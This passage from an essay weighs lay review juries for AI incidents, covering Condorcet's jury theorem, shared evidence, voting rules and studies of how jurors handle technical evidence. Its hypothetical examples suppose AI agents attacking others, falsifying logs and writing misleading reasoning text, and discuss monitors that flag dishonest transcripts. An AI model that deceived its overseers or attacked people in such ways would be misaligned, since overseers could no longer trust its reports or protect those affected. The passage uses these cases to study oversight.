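Teaching jurors makes each of them somewhat more likely to be right, and these small gains can make a panel's vote much more accurate. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed how in 1785. His jury theorem is the best mathematical argument for letting many amateurs decide a question instead of one specialist. It also shows when a group of amateurs will do far worse than any one of them alone.

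### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The jurors choose between two options, one of which is correct.
2. Each juror has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is above one half.
3. The votes are independent, so one juror's being right makes no other juror more or less likely to be right.
4. The majority decides.

For an odd number *n* of jurors, the probability that the majority is right is

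P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n. With three jurors at 0.6, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 13 jurors the figure is 77 percent. It keeps rising towards 100 percent as the panel grows.

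Together, 17 jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time are therefore at least as accurate as an expert who is right 80 percent of the time. Matching an expert who is right 90 percent of the time takes about 40 such jurors. A panel of 501, the size of an Athenian jury, would be right 99 percent of the time even if each juror were right only 55 percent of the time.

If *p* is below one half, a majority vote becomes less accurate as the jury grows. Thirteen jurors at 0.4 reach the right answer only 23 percent of the time. With 501 jurors at 0.45, the majority is right about 1 percent of the time, while any one of them alone would be right 45 percent of the time.

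So the group's accuracy depends heavily on whether jurors are each right more than half the time, which will vary between questions in a single case. Most adults probably are when they judge whether a manager dismissed a warning. Without teaching, they are probably wrong more often than right about whether a fall from six repeats in 20 replays to two could be chance. Teaching jurors also helps more than adding jurors. If each juror is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of 13 will be right 94 percent of the time. Matching that with jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time would take nearly 60 of them.

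The first assumption excludes some questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem applies only if an answer is correct independently of the vote. The question of whether an agent falsified its log has such an answer. The question of how much risk a company may impose on strangers might have one too, if society already holds a standard that the jurors are trying to apply. If the jurors are creating the standard as they vote, the theorem gives no reason for or against using them.

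Having more than two options is a smaller problem. Suppose jurors must pick one of three causes for an incident, and each juror has a 40 percent chance of picking the right one and a 30 percent chance of picking each of the others. Most jurors will be wrong, but in a large panel the right cause will still usually get the most votes.

Jurors also differ in ability, and adding weaker members to a panel can make it less accurate. If an expert who is right 80 percent of the time sits with two laypeople who are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right only 74 percent of the time, because the two laypeople can outvote the expert. With twelve laypeople and the expert, accuracy rises to 81 percent. This is a good reason not to give an assessor one vote on a very small panel. Enlarging a panel drawn by lot doesn't create this problem, because a lottery doesn't pick the most able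 people first, so later members are on average as able as earlier ones.

### When every juror sees the same evidence

Independence is the least realistic assumption, and a secret ballot doesn't ensure it. Athenian jurors voted secretly and without formal discussion, but they had all just heard the same two speeches, and a speech that misled one juror would probably mislead others.

Condorcet's model gives each juror a separate clue about the truth. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) instead assumed that the truth produces one body of evidence, on which every juror votes. Any body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, which is the one a perfect observer would give without knowing the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching it. But the ideal interpretation can itself be wrong, for example when the wind blows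 an innocent person's hair to a crime scene.

They prove that as the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and no higher. If *q* is that probability and *M* is the probability from Condorcet's formula, the majority is right with probability

q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M).

The second term covers panels that misread misleading evidence and so reach the truth by accident.

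Suppose the evidence points the right way 85 percent of the time. If thirteen jurors each have a 0.6 chance of reading it correctly, their majority vote is right 69 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent if the evidence never misled. For 501 jurors with a 0.55 chance each, the figure drops from 99 percent to 84. A million jurors could not do better than 85 percent, and neither could an expert who read the same file perfectly. This limit therefore favours the expert only if the expert can get evidence that the jurors can't.

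Agreement among jurors is also weaker evidence than it seems if they all rely on the same information. Suppose that the developer is equally likely to have been careless or not, and that each of twelve jurors has a 0.6 chance of judging correctly. Without conferring, all twelve conclude that the developer was careless. If each had separate evidence, the chance that they were right would be over 99 percent. If they shared evidence that points the right way 85 percent of the time, it would be about 84 percent. Dietrich and List (2004) add, in the published version of their paper, that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how strict that standard is.

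When all the records of an incident come from the developer, the evidence is unlikely to mislead equally in both directions, because the developer has a strong incentive to hand over whatever shows that it took care. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer's records show its care 95 percent of the time, while a careless developer's records show its carelessness only 75 percent of the time. If the two kinds of developer are equally common, the records are still right 85 percent of the time on average, but a very large jury would condemn 5 percent of the careful developers and clear 25 percent of the careless ones. Nobody knows the real figures, but it is much easier to predict that the errors would favor careless developers than to predict how common those errors would be.

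Evidence from outside the developer would help with this, but more jurors would not. The victim's own server logs could expose a false account of the attack, and a former employee could say what the staff had known. If such evidence corrected half of the misleading files, the share of careless developers cleared would fall from 25 percent to about 12 percent. Ordinary trial rules don't let jurors look for evidence themselves, so a review jury needs someone with the power to demand it.

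### Cases in which most people go wrong

Dietrich and List assume that jurors are more likely than not to interpret any body of evidence as a perfect observer would. This assumption is generous because some sound evidence is easy to misread, which the average juror's record across all cases does not show.

Imagine that four cases in five are easy, and each juror has a 70 percent chance of judging them correctly. The fifth contains misleading evidence, such as reasoning text that looks candid but isn't, and each juror's chance falls to 40 percent. A juror is then right in 64 percent of cases overall. A majority of 501 jurors would get nearly every easy case right and nearly every hard one wrong, for an accuracy of about 80 percent, whereas putting 0.64 into Condorcet's formula would give almost 100 percent. A majority of 13 jurors would also be right about 80 percent of the time, because it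 would get a few easy cases wrong but some hard ones right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger panels still do better if jurors tend towards competence, meaning that cases where a juror has a 60 percent chance of being right are at least as common as cases where the chance is 40 percent, with the same true of 70 and 30 percent, and so on. The invented example breaks that condition because it has 40 percent cases but no 60 percent cases. It would make more sense to find the trap and warn the jurors about it than to add 488 jurors.

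### How many jurors must agree

Condorcet assumed a simple majority, but American criminal juries must be unanimous. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) constructed a model in which a jury that must be unanimous can be more likely than one deciding by majority both to convict an innocent defendant and to acquit a guilty one. People usually suppose that unanimity protects the innocent but lets some of the guilty go.

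Suppose 13 jurors must all agree to find a developer careless, and any other result clears it. One juror leans towards clearing it. Her vote matters only if the other twelve have all voted "careless", because otherwise the developer is already cleared. She should therefore ask what to believe if twelve people, each with their own impression of the evidence, all disagree with her. If each juror is 60 percent reliable and the odds started out even, the developer was almost certainly careless in that case, so she votes "careless" against her own opinion.

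If everyone reasons like this, the votes no longer reflect what the jurors think. If the jurors also regard the two kinds of error as equally bad, then in the model's equilibrium those who lean towards clearing the developer still vote against it 84 percent of the time. Under unanimity, a panel of 13 condemns 28 percent of careful developers and misses 57 percent of careless ones. Under simple majority, the same 13 people would make each kind of error 23 percent of the time. Adding jurors under unanimity can increase the risk to careful developers, since a panel of three would condemn only 21 percent of them.

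Few real jurors are likely to reason this way. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen calls the work "an abstract mathematical model" and not a case for abolishing unanimity, partly because its jurors never talk to each other. The model also leaves out hung juries. Povilonis (2026) notes that 49 American states require a unanimous vote to acquit as well as to convict in serious criminal cases, so a single vote to acquit there doesn't free the defendant. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added mistrials and communication to the model separately. With either addition, jurors could sensibly vote as they believed under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produced fewer errors than any other voting rule.

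Laboratory evidence supports the emphasis on discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different results, much as theory predicts. Discussion considerably reduced these differences and made the groups' decisions more efficient under every rule. Gerardi and Yariv's *Deliberative Voting* (2007) shows theoretically that, with discussion, a wide range of rules short of unanimity can allow the same set of outcomes.

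The voting rule still matters for a review jury, because jurors won't always agree after discussion. Suppose 13 jurors, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, voted without talking. Requiring nine votes for a finding of carelessness, instead of a simple majority of seven, would cut the share of careful developers wrongly found careless from 23 percent to 3, but raise the share of careless developers missed from 23 percent to 65. A high threshold is right if the finding leads to punishment. If the jury only advises a regulator, missing a dangerous practice is about as bad as criticising a safe one, and a simple majority with a published vote count would be more useful.

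A unanimous count deserves some suspicion too. *When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper on collective verdicts, points out that judges under someone's control may look much like honest judges who all agree. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict. That rule would be strange for a review jury, but when 13 jurors unanimously clear a developer that supplied all the records, readers should ask whether the jurors had any other source that could have given them reason to doubt the developer.

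### What discussion adds and distorts

Discussion lets jurors pool what they noticed, much as Aristotle thought a crowd could. One juror may have spotted a gap in the timestamps, while another has worked somewhere that restarted a system too soon and knows what the emails look like in such a case. Once they talk, each can use what the other knows. Each juror becomes more competent, but their votes become more alike because they draw on more of the same information. This is usually worthwhile, since a panel gains nothing from jurors whose votes are independent only because they lack relevant facts.

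Discussion can make a jury less accurate if jurors copy a person instead of learning from an argument. If 13 jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 77 percent of the time. If each of the other 12 instead follows a persuasive foreman half the time, the panel's accuracy falls to 61 percent, which is hardly better than the foreman alone. If the foreman is right 80 percent of the time, the panel reaches 80 percent. Deferring to a confident juror therefore greatly reduces accuracy unless that juror also knows more than the others, in which case it is harmless or even helpful.

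A simple precaution is to have every juror write down a provisional answer, with a reason, before anyone speaks. Each juror then forms a view before hearing the foreman's, and a juror who changes her mind can look back at her first reason to see what changed. A secret final vote would also help.

### Can diversity beat ability?

A bolder argument for random selection is that a mixed group can outperform a team of the best individuals. It comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

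Their problem solvers were simple search programs. The researchers placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each program had three step sizes, for example 1, 4 and 11. It tried each step in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps reached one. In a group, each program started where the previous one had stopped, and the group stopped when none of its programs could find a higher value.

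With steps of up to 20 places, a team of the ten programs with the best individual scores reached an average value of 93.5, while a team of ten programs picked at random reached 96.1. Hong and Page attribute this to the best programs being similar to one another and so getting stuck in the same places. They also offered a theorem to explain the result, and Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

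*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, argues that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. Her example uses six programs, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by throwing the die 50 times will almost certainly include all six programs. A group made up of the best 50 from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best program. The first group does better because the theorem assumes that all six programs together always find the answer, that the best one alone sometimes fails, and that extra copies add nothing. Thompson notes that ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall, as ten copies of a program would.

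Thompson reproduced the simulation but rejected its conclusion. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random group, so diversity could hardly explain why random groups succeeded. The measure only counts how often two programs' step sizes disagree, and she remarked that one could as easily call it hostility and conclude that team members should hate each other. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded, more mildly, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The result also depends on assigning values to points at random. If neighbouring points have similar values, as in most real problems, teams of the best performers can win.

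Two features of the simulation make it a poor guide to juries even if Thompson is wrong. First, in one typical run with steps of up to 12, the best program scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, but the gap between a security engineer and a shop assistant reading an agent's log is surely much wider. Second, the programs could see at once whether a new point was higher than the last. A juror who hears a new theory of why an agent attacked has no such measure of whether it is better than the previous one, and recognising the better theory is most of a juror's job. The argument therefore applies better to a team of investigators looking for possible causes than to jurors, who must choose between them.

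### Panel size and what the jurors know

A simpler reason to want varied jurors is that some of them may know something useful. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, a simulation in the Computational Model Library, suggests that when one subgroup has particularly strong evidence, a jury may need that subgroup to take part to reach a correct verdict. A lottery can't guarantee that members of the subgroup will be selected, but a larger panel makes it more likely.

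Suppose 5 percent of the pool has training that would help in reading an agent's records. The chance that a panel of twelve includes nobody with that training is 0.95^12, or 54 percent, so the chance that it includes at least one such person is 46 percent. The chance of two or more is only 12 percent, which matters because a second trained juror could catch the first one's mistakes during deliberation.

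The table uses odd numbers of jurors to avoid tied votes. Each juror has a 60 percent chance of reading the evidence correctly.

| Jurors | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, shared evidence that is sound 85% of the time | At least one trained juror | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 5% | None |
| 13 | 77% | 69% | 49% | 14% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% | 72% | 36% |
| 51 | 93% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
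| 501 | Over 99.9% | 85% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The gains continue up to 51 jurors, but the figures assume that jurors stay equally competent as the panel grows, and they may not. In a larger panel, each juror has less chance to speak and less reason to work hard, since one vote seldom changes the result. A panel of about 25 looks like a reasonable compromise, because the jurors could discuss the evidence in smaller groups and then together. That is roughly the top of the range for Crosby's original citizens' juries. But more than a quarter of such panels would have no member with relevant training, and the jurors on them would depend entirely on their teachers and the witnesses.

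## How well juries have understood technical evidence

The 60 percent in that table is an assumption, and real jurors may judge evidence better or worse. Their accuracy is hard to measure because in most real cases nobody knows the correct verdict. Researchers have instead compared juries with judges, filmed juries deliberating, and staged trials in which they know which evidence is sound.

In a technical case, jurors have to follow testimony, weigh statistics, notice when a study is badly designed, and ignore things that have no bearing on whether the evidence is right, such as how famous an expert's university is. On the whole, they are fairly good at following testimony and rather bad at noticing flaws in research.

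### Judges and juries at the same trials

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked 555 American judges how they would have decided criminal cases tried by juries in their courtrooms. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with trials from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The judges in this study wrote down their verdicts before the juries returned theirs.

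| | Kalven and Zeisel: 3,576 trials, 1954 to 1958 | Eisenberg and colleagues: 318 trials, 2000 to 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Agreement was 78 percent in the 1950s and 75 percent almost fifty years later. It ranged from 64 percent in Washington to 89 percent in Phoenix. These figures count each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

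When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Eisenberg and colleagues think this is because juries demand stronger proof. They asked judges to rate the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. In cases the judge rated 4, judges would have convicted about 65 percent of the time, while juries convicted about half the time.

A review jury would also need a standard of proof, and some evidence suggests that jurors don't adjust well from one standard to another. In an older survey cited by Eisenberg and colleagues, researchers asked judges and jurors to express legal standards as probabilities. Judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at 89 percent and the ordinary civil standard at 61 percent, while jurors put them at 79 and 77 percent. Only 25 jurors took part, but if they were typical, telling a review jury that it need only find a cause probable, not certain, might make little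 difference.

Juries mostly disagreed with judges no more often in difficult cases than in simple ones. If they went wrong because they couldn't follow difficult evidence, disagreement should have been more common in the difficult cases. Judge and jury agreed 76 percent of the time when the judge thought the evidence simple and 81 percent when the judge thought it moderately complex. They agreed in only seven (54 percent) of the 13 cases that judges considered highly complex. That may be a real drop, but with 13 cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 81 percent. In the 16 cases that jurors themselves found highly complex, they agreed with the judge 13 times. The results are reassuring about ordinary felony trials, but very few of those can have been as technical as a dispute over the Hugging Face break-in.

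### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

A judge and a jury can agree and both be wrong, and they will often agree by chance. Excluding hung juries, the judges in the later study would have convicted about 82 percent of defendants, and the juries convicted about 70 percent. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) points out that two sets of verdicts chosen at random in those proportions would agree 62 percent of the time. The actual agreement rate was 77 percent, which is better than chance but not by a huge margin.

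Spencer then estimated how accurate the juries were. Suppose that judges and juries are each right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If agreement is 0.77, *p* is about 0.87, so about one verdict in eight was wrong. The same calculation gives 0.89 for Kalven and Zeisel's trials. The equation for 0.77 has a second solution, 0.13, because a judge and jury who were each wrong 87% of the time would agree just as often. Spencer takes the larger value, which seems reasonable, though the agreement rate alone cannot justify that choice.

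Even 87 percent is probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so evidence that misleads one will often mislead the other, and their shared mistakes count as agreement. With some further assumptions, Spencer estimated that these juries convicted 25 percent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14 percent of those who were guilty. The margins of error are wide and the trials were not a random sample, so these estimates can't be generalized to all juries. In an AI case, a judge and jury who read the same one-sided file from the developer would probably agree with each other.

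A jury's agreement with a judge is even weaker evidence that the jury understood the case when the question is scientific. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state court judges about the tests that the Supreme Court has told judges to apply to scientific evidence. Only about 6 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and about 4 percent of error rates. According to *Juries Judging Science*, a research review by Hans (2025), about 7 percent of federal judges have a degree in science or technology.

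CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), a survey by an American research centre for forensic statistics, found that judges tended to underestimate how often forensic methods go wrong, but much less than lay people did.

Hans argues that juries should still be compared with judges, because a judge would decide the case if the jury didn't. That is true of a lawsuit such as California's, but the main alternative to a review jury would be a panel of specialists. Studies of judges can't show how jurors would compare with specialists.

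### Inside the jury room

American courts almost never let outsiders watch a jury deliberate. Arizona's Supreme Court made an exception for the psychologist and lawyer Shari Diamond, whose team filmed fifty civil juries on the condition that only the researchers saw the tapes. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Researching Law* (2007), 95 percent of the jurors agreed to take part. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, by Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, came out of this project.

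Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses, which give some idea of what the jurors were thinking about. Hans reports that of the 257 questions they asked experts, only about 15 (5.8 percent) concerned an expert's credentials or experience, while a third concerned the cause of the injury or damage. Jurors choosing between experts by reputation would surely have asked more about it. On the tapes, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

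In *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations* (2012), Diamond, Murphy and Rose used the same recordings to study how jurors handled the judge's legal instructions. They rejected the traditional view that jurors either ignore the law or get hopelessly confused by it.

This is good evidence that jurors take technical testimony seriously, but weaker evidence that they understand it, because a juror can ask a sensible question about causation and still misunderstand the answer. The jurors also knew they were being filmed, and their cases were typical civil disputes. Most people can picture a car crash without training, but nobody on an ordinary jury would have pictured 1,200 agents exchanging messages.

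The legal scholar Richard Lempert reviewed thirteen complex jury trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, including disputes over asbestos, polluted groundwater, junk bonds and trade secrets. According to Hans, Lempert rated eleven of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two hard to defend. The jurors in the trade secrets case seemed mystified by the chemistry, but all except one favoured a sensible verdict, because deciding the dispute fairly didn't require a chemist's understanding.

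When verdicts were poor, Lempert mostly blamed the lawyers and judges:

- In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The jury therefore paid every plaintiff as though he would become as ill as the sickest of them. In fact the disease varies, but the defence called nobody to explain that.
- In the groundwater case, the jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and got a confusing answer. They guessed wrong and gave inconsistent answers, and the decision did not survive.

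Both mistakes could easily happen in an AI case. If a witness testified that a model that has attacked once will keep attacking, and nobody described the replays, the jury would have no reason to doubt the claim. However, Lempert decided for himself which verdicts were defensible, and the thirteen trials are not a representative sample because they were ones that happened to attract a writer.

### Following an unfamiliar science

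Staged trials let researchers check jurors' answers. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware and formed them into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a roughly hour-long filmed trial of a man accused of robbing a bank. Police had found two hairs in the robber's sweatshirt, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line normally shares it. Most jurors had never heard of this kind of DNA.

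The jurors picked up the basic facts well. Even before deliberating, 89 percent knew that mitochondrial DNA identifies people less precisely than the ordinary kind. The researchers had also included a misleading suspect, a half-brother of the defendant who lived nearby and had the same father but a different mother. None of the experts or lawyers explained why the DNA match didn't point to him, but 90 percent of the jurors had worked it out by the end of their deliberations.

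The jurors answered an average of 5.6 out of eight factual questions correctly before deliberation and 5.8 after it. Education made more difference to their scores than deliberation did, and jurors with less schooling gained the most from deliberating.

The jurors had more trouble with the point on which the experts disagreed. Some people carry more than one version of their mitochondrial DNA, so two hairs from the same head can differ slightly. The laboratory therefore did not rule out a man whose DNA differed from that of the hairs at only one position. A fair estimate of how many men could have left the hairs had to include these near matches. The prosecution's expert counted only exact matches and got 1 man in 5,072. The prosecutor then told the jury that this did not matter, because the defendant had only one version. That was a mistake, since the question was how many other men the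 test would fail to rule out.

About two thirds of the jurors gave the right answer when the researchers asked about this afterwards. In the jury rooms, however, several jurors repeated the prosecutor's argument as if it settled the matter. Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses, because the question had only two possible answers besides "don't know". If a third of the jurors had known the answer and everyone else had guessed, about two thirds would still have been right. The share who knew was probably higher than a third, since jurors who were unsure could choose "don't know" instead of guessing.

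This result is worrying for a review jury, which would hear only cases where the facts are disputed. Jurors would quickly learn what a replay is, but they would find it much harder to see why a plausible argument about replays was wrong, particularly if a confident lawyer had just made it.

The retired judge Michael Dann, Hans and Kaye gave some of the 60 juries extra help to test its effect. Hans reports that jurors did better if they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference to comprehension in this study, though both often help in other studies. The trial lasted only an hour and had two experts, so jurors had little to forget. A week-long hearing would be a fairer test of note-taking.

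Teaching jurors the background before they hear the evidence also seems to work. In a small study, an introductory video greatly increased people's knowledge of the patent system. But some patent lawyers complained that the video took the patent office's side and could bias jurors. An introduction to AI agents would cause at least as much argument, since the parties might disagree about whether an agent can intend anything.

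### Weighing statistics

One juror in the Delaware experiment returned during deliberation to "the 99.98% that it was from him". The juror had apparently taken 1 in 5,072, which is about 0.02 percent, and subtracted it from 100. Psychologists call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The 0.02 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen man would match, whereas the chance that the defendant is innocent also depends on how many other men could have committed the crime and on the rest of the evidence.

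Jurors could easily make the same mistake with software that monitors AI agents. Suppose a monitor catches every dishonest transcript and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, and only one transcript in 200 is dishonest. Out of 20,000 transcripts, the monitor would flag 100 dishonest ones and 199 honest ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be false. A juror who considered only the 1 percent error rate might conclude that a flagged transcript is 99 percent likely to be dishonest.

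The opposite error, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss a match altogether because others would match too. A developer's lawyer could make this error by arguing that the alarm meant nothing because most alarms are false. In this example, the alarm raised the chance of dishonesty from 0.5 percent to about 33 percent, which is plenty of reason to look further.

People also react to the way an expert words a number. As Hans explains, a match probability of 0.001 impresses people more than odds of 1 in 1,000, although the two are equal. In one experiment, people who were poor with numbers were less likely than others to see that "10 out of 100" psychiatric patients becoming violent meant 10 percent. An expert could therefore choose wording that makes a model sound safer or more dangerous. Tables and diagrams reduce the effect.

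Most of the evidence suggests that jurors don't let an impressive number overwhelm everything else, though critics of juries often fear they do. Hans and colleagues report that mock jurors generally give a DNA match less weight than it should have under probability theory. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper showed mock jurors a price-fixing case in which some heard an expert explain a statistical model and others heard a more concrete comparison. The complex statistical testimony did not overwhelm the jurors.

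This may be partly because jurors understand a trial by building a story from it. They take in evidence that fits the story and may disregard evidence that doesn't, and statistics are hard to fit into a story. In an AI case, jurors would therefore tend to give more weight to an agent's reasoning text than to replays. If the agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it", they would have a motive and a plot, which they couldn't get from hearing that the behaviour recurred in 6 of 20 replays. Jurors could then rely most on the type of evidence most likely to leave out what caused the behaviour.

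Careful wording by an expert may not help much either. In 2020 Brandon Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and William Crozier had mock jurors read about a criminal case in which a firearms examiner linked a bullet to the defendant's gun. Critics had persuaded courts and the US Department of Justice to make such examiners express less certainty. Most of the cautious versions led to about as many guilty verdicts as the old claim of a definite match. Only testimony that the examiner could not exclude the gun led to fewer. If this is typical, jurors who are told that an AI model's logs are "consistent with" deliberate deception will probably take this to mean that the model deceived people deliberately.

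### Noticing flaws in research

Jurors do worst at telling good research from bad. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a child abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. Each participant read about one of four versions of the study, of which one was sound, one lacked a control group and two had other serious flaws. Participants rated the sound version higher than the one without a control group, but no higher than the other two.

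Each of these flaws could occur in the replays of an AI incident:

- **No control group.** Investigators add a warning to the model's instructions and report that it misbehaved in only 2 of 20 runs, without running the original version for comparison. Jurors would have some chance of noticing this.
- **A confound**, meaning that something else changed at the same time. The runs with the warning also used a newer version of the model, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. The participants missed this kind of flaw.
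- **Experimenter bias.** The developer's own engineers, who know which result the company wants, decide which runs count as misbehaviour. The participants missed this too.

It is surprising that the jurors missed the bias, because most people know that employees may see what their employer wants them to see. The jurors apparently didn't apply that knowledge to a scientist describing a procedure. A direct question, such as who had sorted the runs and whether that person knew which version each run came from, would probably remind them of it.

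Many people lack the background to spot even the simpler flaw. In a national survey that Hans cites, 60 percent of American adults could identify the value of a control group, and 50 percent could recognise a scientific hypothesis. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, by a psychologist who has long studied the problem, concludes that judges and lawyers, like juries, evaluate expert evidence poorly.

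Even if jurors notice a flaw in a study, it may not change their verdict. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* reports an experiment in which the quality of a study had no effect on judgements of guilt. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because participants read short summaries online, had no conflicting evidence to weigh, and never discussed the case with anyone.

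### Credentials, jargon and character

*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) is the standard experiment on whether jurors believe the more distinguished expert. Its 54 participants watched a filmed trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. In some versions, the worker's expert had degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, while in others the expert came from obscure colleges and had published much less. The expert also spoke either plainly, about liver disease in rats and mice, or in jargon, about "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". The content was otherwise the same.

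When the expert used jargon, 91 percent of the mock jurors found for the worker if the expert was distinguished, and 64 percent if he wasn't. When the expert spoke plainly, being distinguished gave him no advantage, and 64 percent found for the worker if he was distinguished, compared with 83 percent if he wasn't. Cooper and colleagues conclude that people who can't follow the testimony rely on the witness's credentials.

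The conclusion is plausible, but the verdicts alone don't establish it. The groups that heard jargon had only 12 and 16 members. In groups that small, a gap like the one between 91 and 64 percent would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time, whereas the paper reports one time in a thousand. Answers to another question, about how likely it was that PCBs had caused the cancer, are better evidence. After jargon, they averaged 96 percent for the distinguished expert and 49 percent for the other.

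The mock jurors also answered without hearing cross-examination or talking to each other. The Arizona jurors, who did talk to each other, seldom asked about credentials. The two findings are compatible if testimony in ordinary civil cases is rarely so obscure that jurors give up on the content. The evidence in an AI incident could well be that obscure, so whoever presides over a review jury should insist that experts use plain words. This takes little effort, and in the experiment plain wording removed the famous expert's advantage.

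Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, staged trials in which one side's expert relied on sound research and the other's on weak research. Individual jurors judged better when something drew their attention to the quality of the research. But in group discussions, jurors who already favoured the sound expert were more likely to persuade the others if they talked more about matters such as credentials. The researchers had suspected this might happen, because an argument about credentials is easy to follow and can persuade people who are unmoved by the science.

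So credentials can help a jury reach the right answer if the jurors who use them have already understood the evidence. If no juror has understood it, arguments about credentials could just as easily help the wrong side. This is another reason to worry about panels without anyone who has relevant training. Long trials make such panels more likely. Cooper and colleagues cite a study which found that jurors in long civil trials were less likely than those in shorter ones to have a college education or specialised knowledge, partly because courts excuse busy professionals.

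Disliking a party can also change how people see the facts. In an experiment that Hans describes, participants read about a speeding driver who caused an accident. Some read that he was rushing home to hide a present for his parents, and others that he was rushing to hide cocaine. Participants thought the driver with the cocaine was more to blame for the accident, though it happened in the same way. Jurors might similarly decide that an AI company they dislike caused an incident that they would have called bad luck at a company they admire.

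Knowledge does not protect people from favoring evidence that fits their views. One study found that the more people knew about science, the more biased they were in judging information about climate change. In another, law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own opinions. A panel of AI specialists with firm views on whether the industry is reckless might therefore be better than a lay jury at explaining away evidence it didn't want to believe.

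### When the evidence comes from an AI system

Few experiments have tested how lay people judge a dispute about AI. In one of the best, from 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one version, the abnormality was a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient. That share fell to 50 percent if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to 73 percent if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

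The researchers then told some participants how often the AI raised false alarms. Support for the patient fell from 73 to 49 percent, so the AI's warning no longer counted against the radiologist. In a second version, about lung cancer, the same information made much less difference.

This suggests that lay people can use an error rate sensibly if someone gives them one, and that a case could be unfair if nobody does. Suppose a developer's monitoring software flagged an agent the day before it attacked someone, and an employee dismissed the warning. Jurors would be inclined to think the employee careless, but to judge fairly they would need to know whether the software raised two false alarms a year or two hundred a day. However, Bernstein's participants read a short description and answered alone, so the experiment can't show whether twelve people would still remember the false alarms after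 a week of testimony.

Real juries have also begun to decide cases about automated systems. The best known is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had bent down to look for a dropped phone. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

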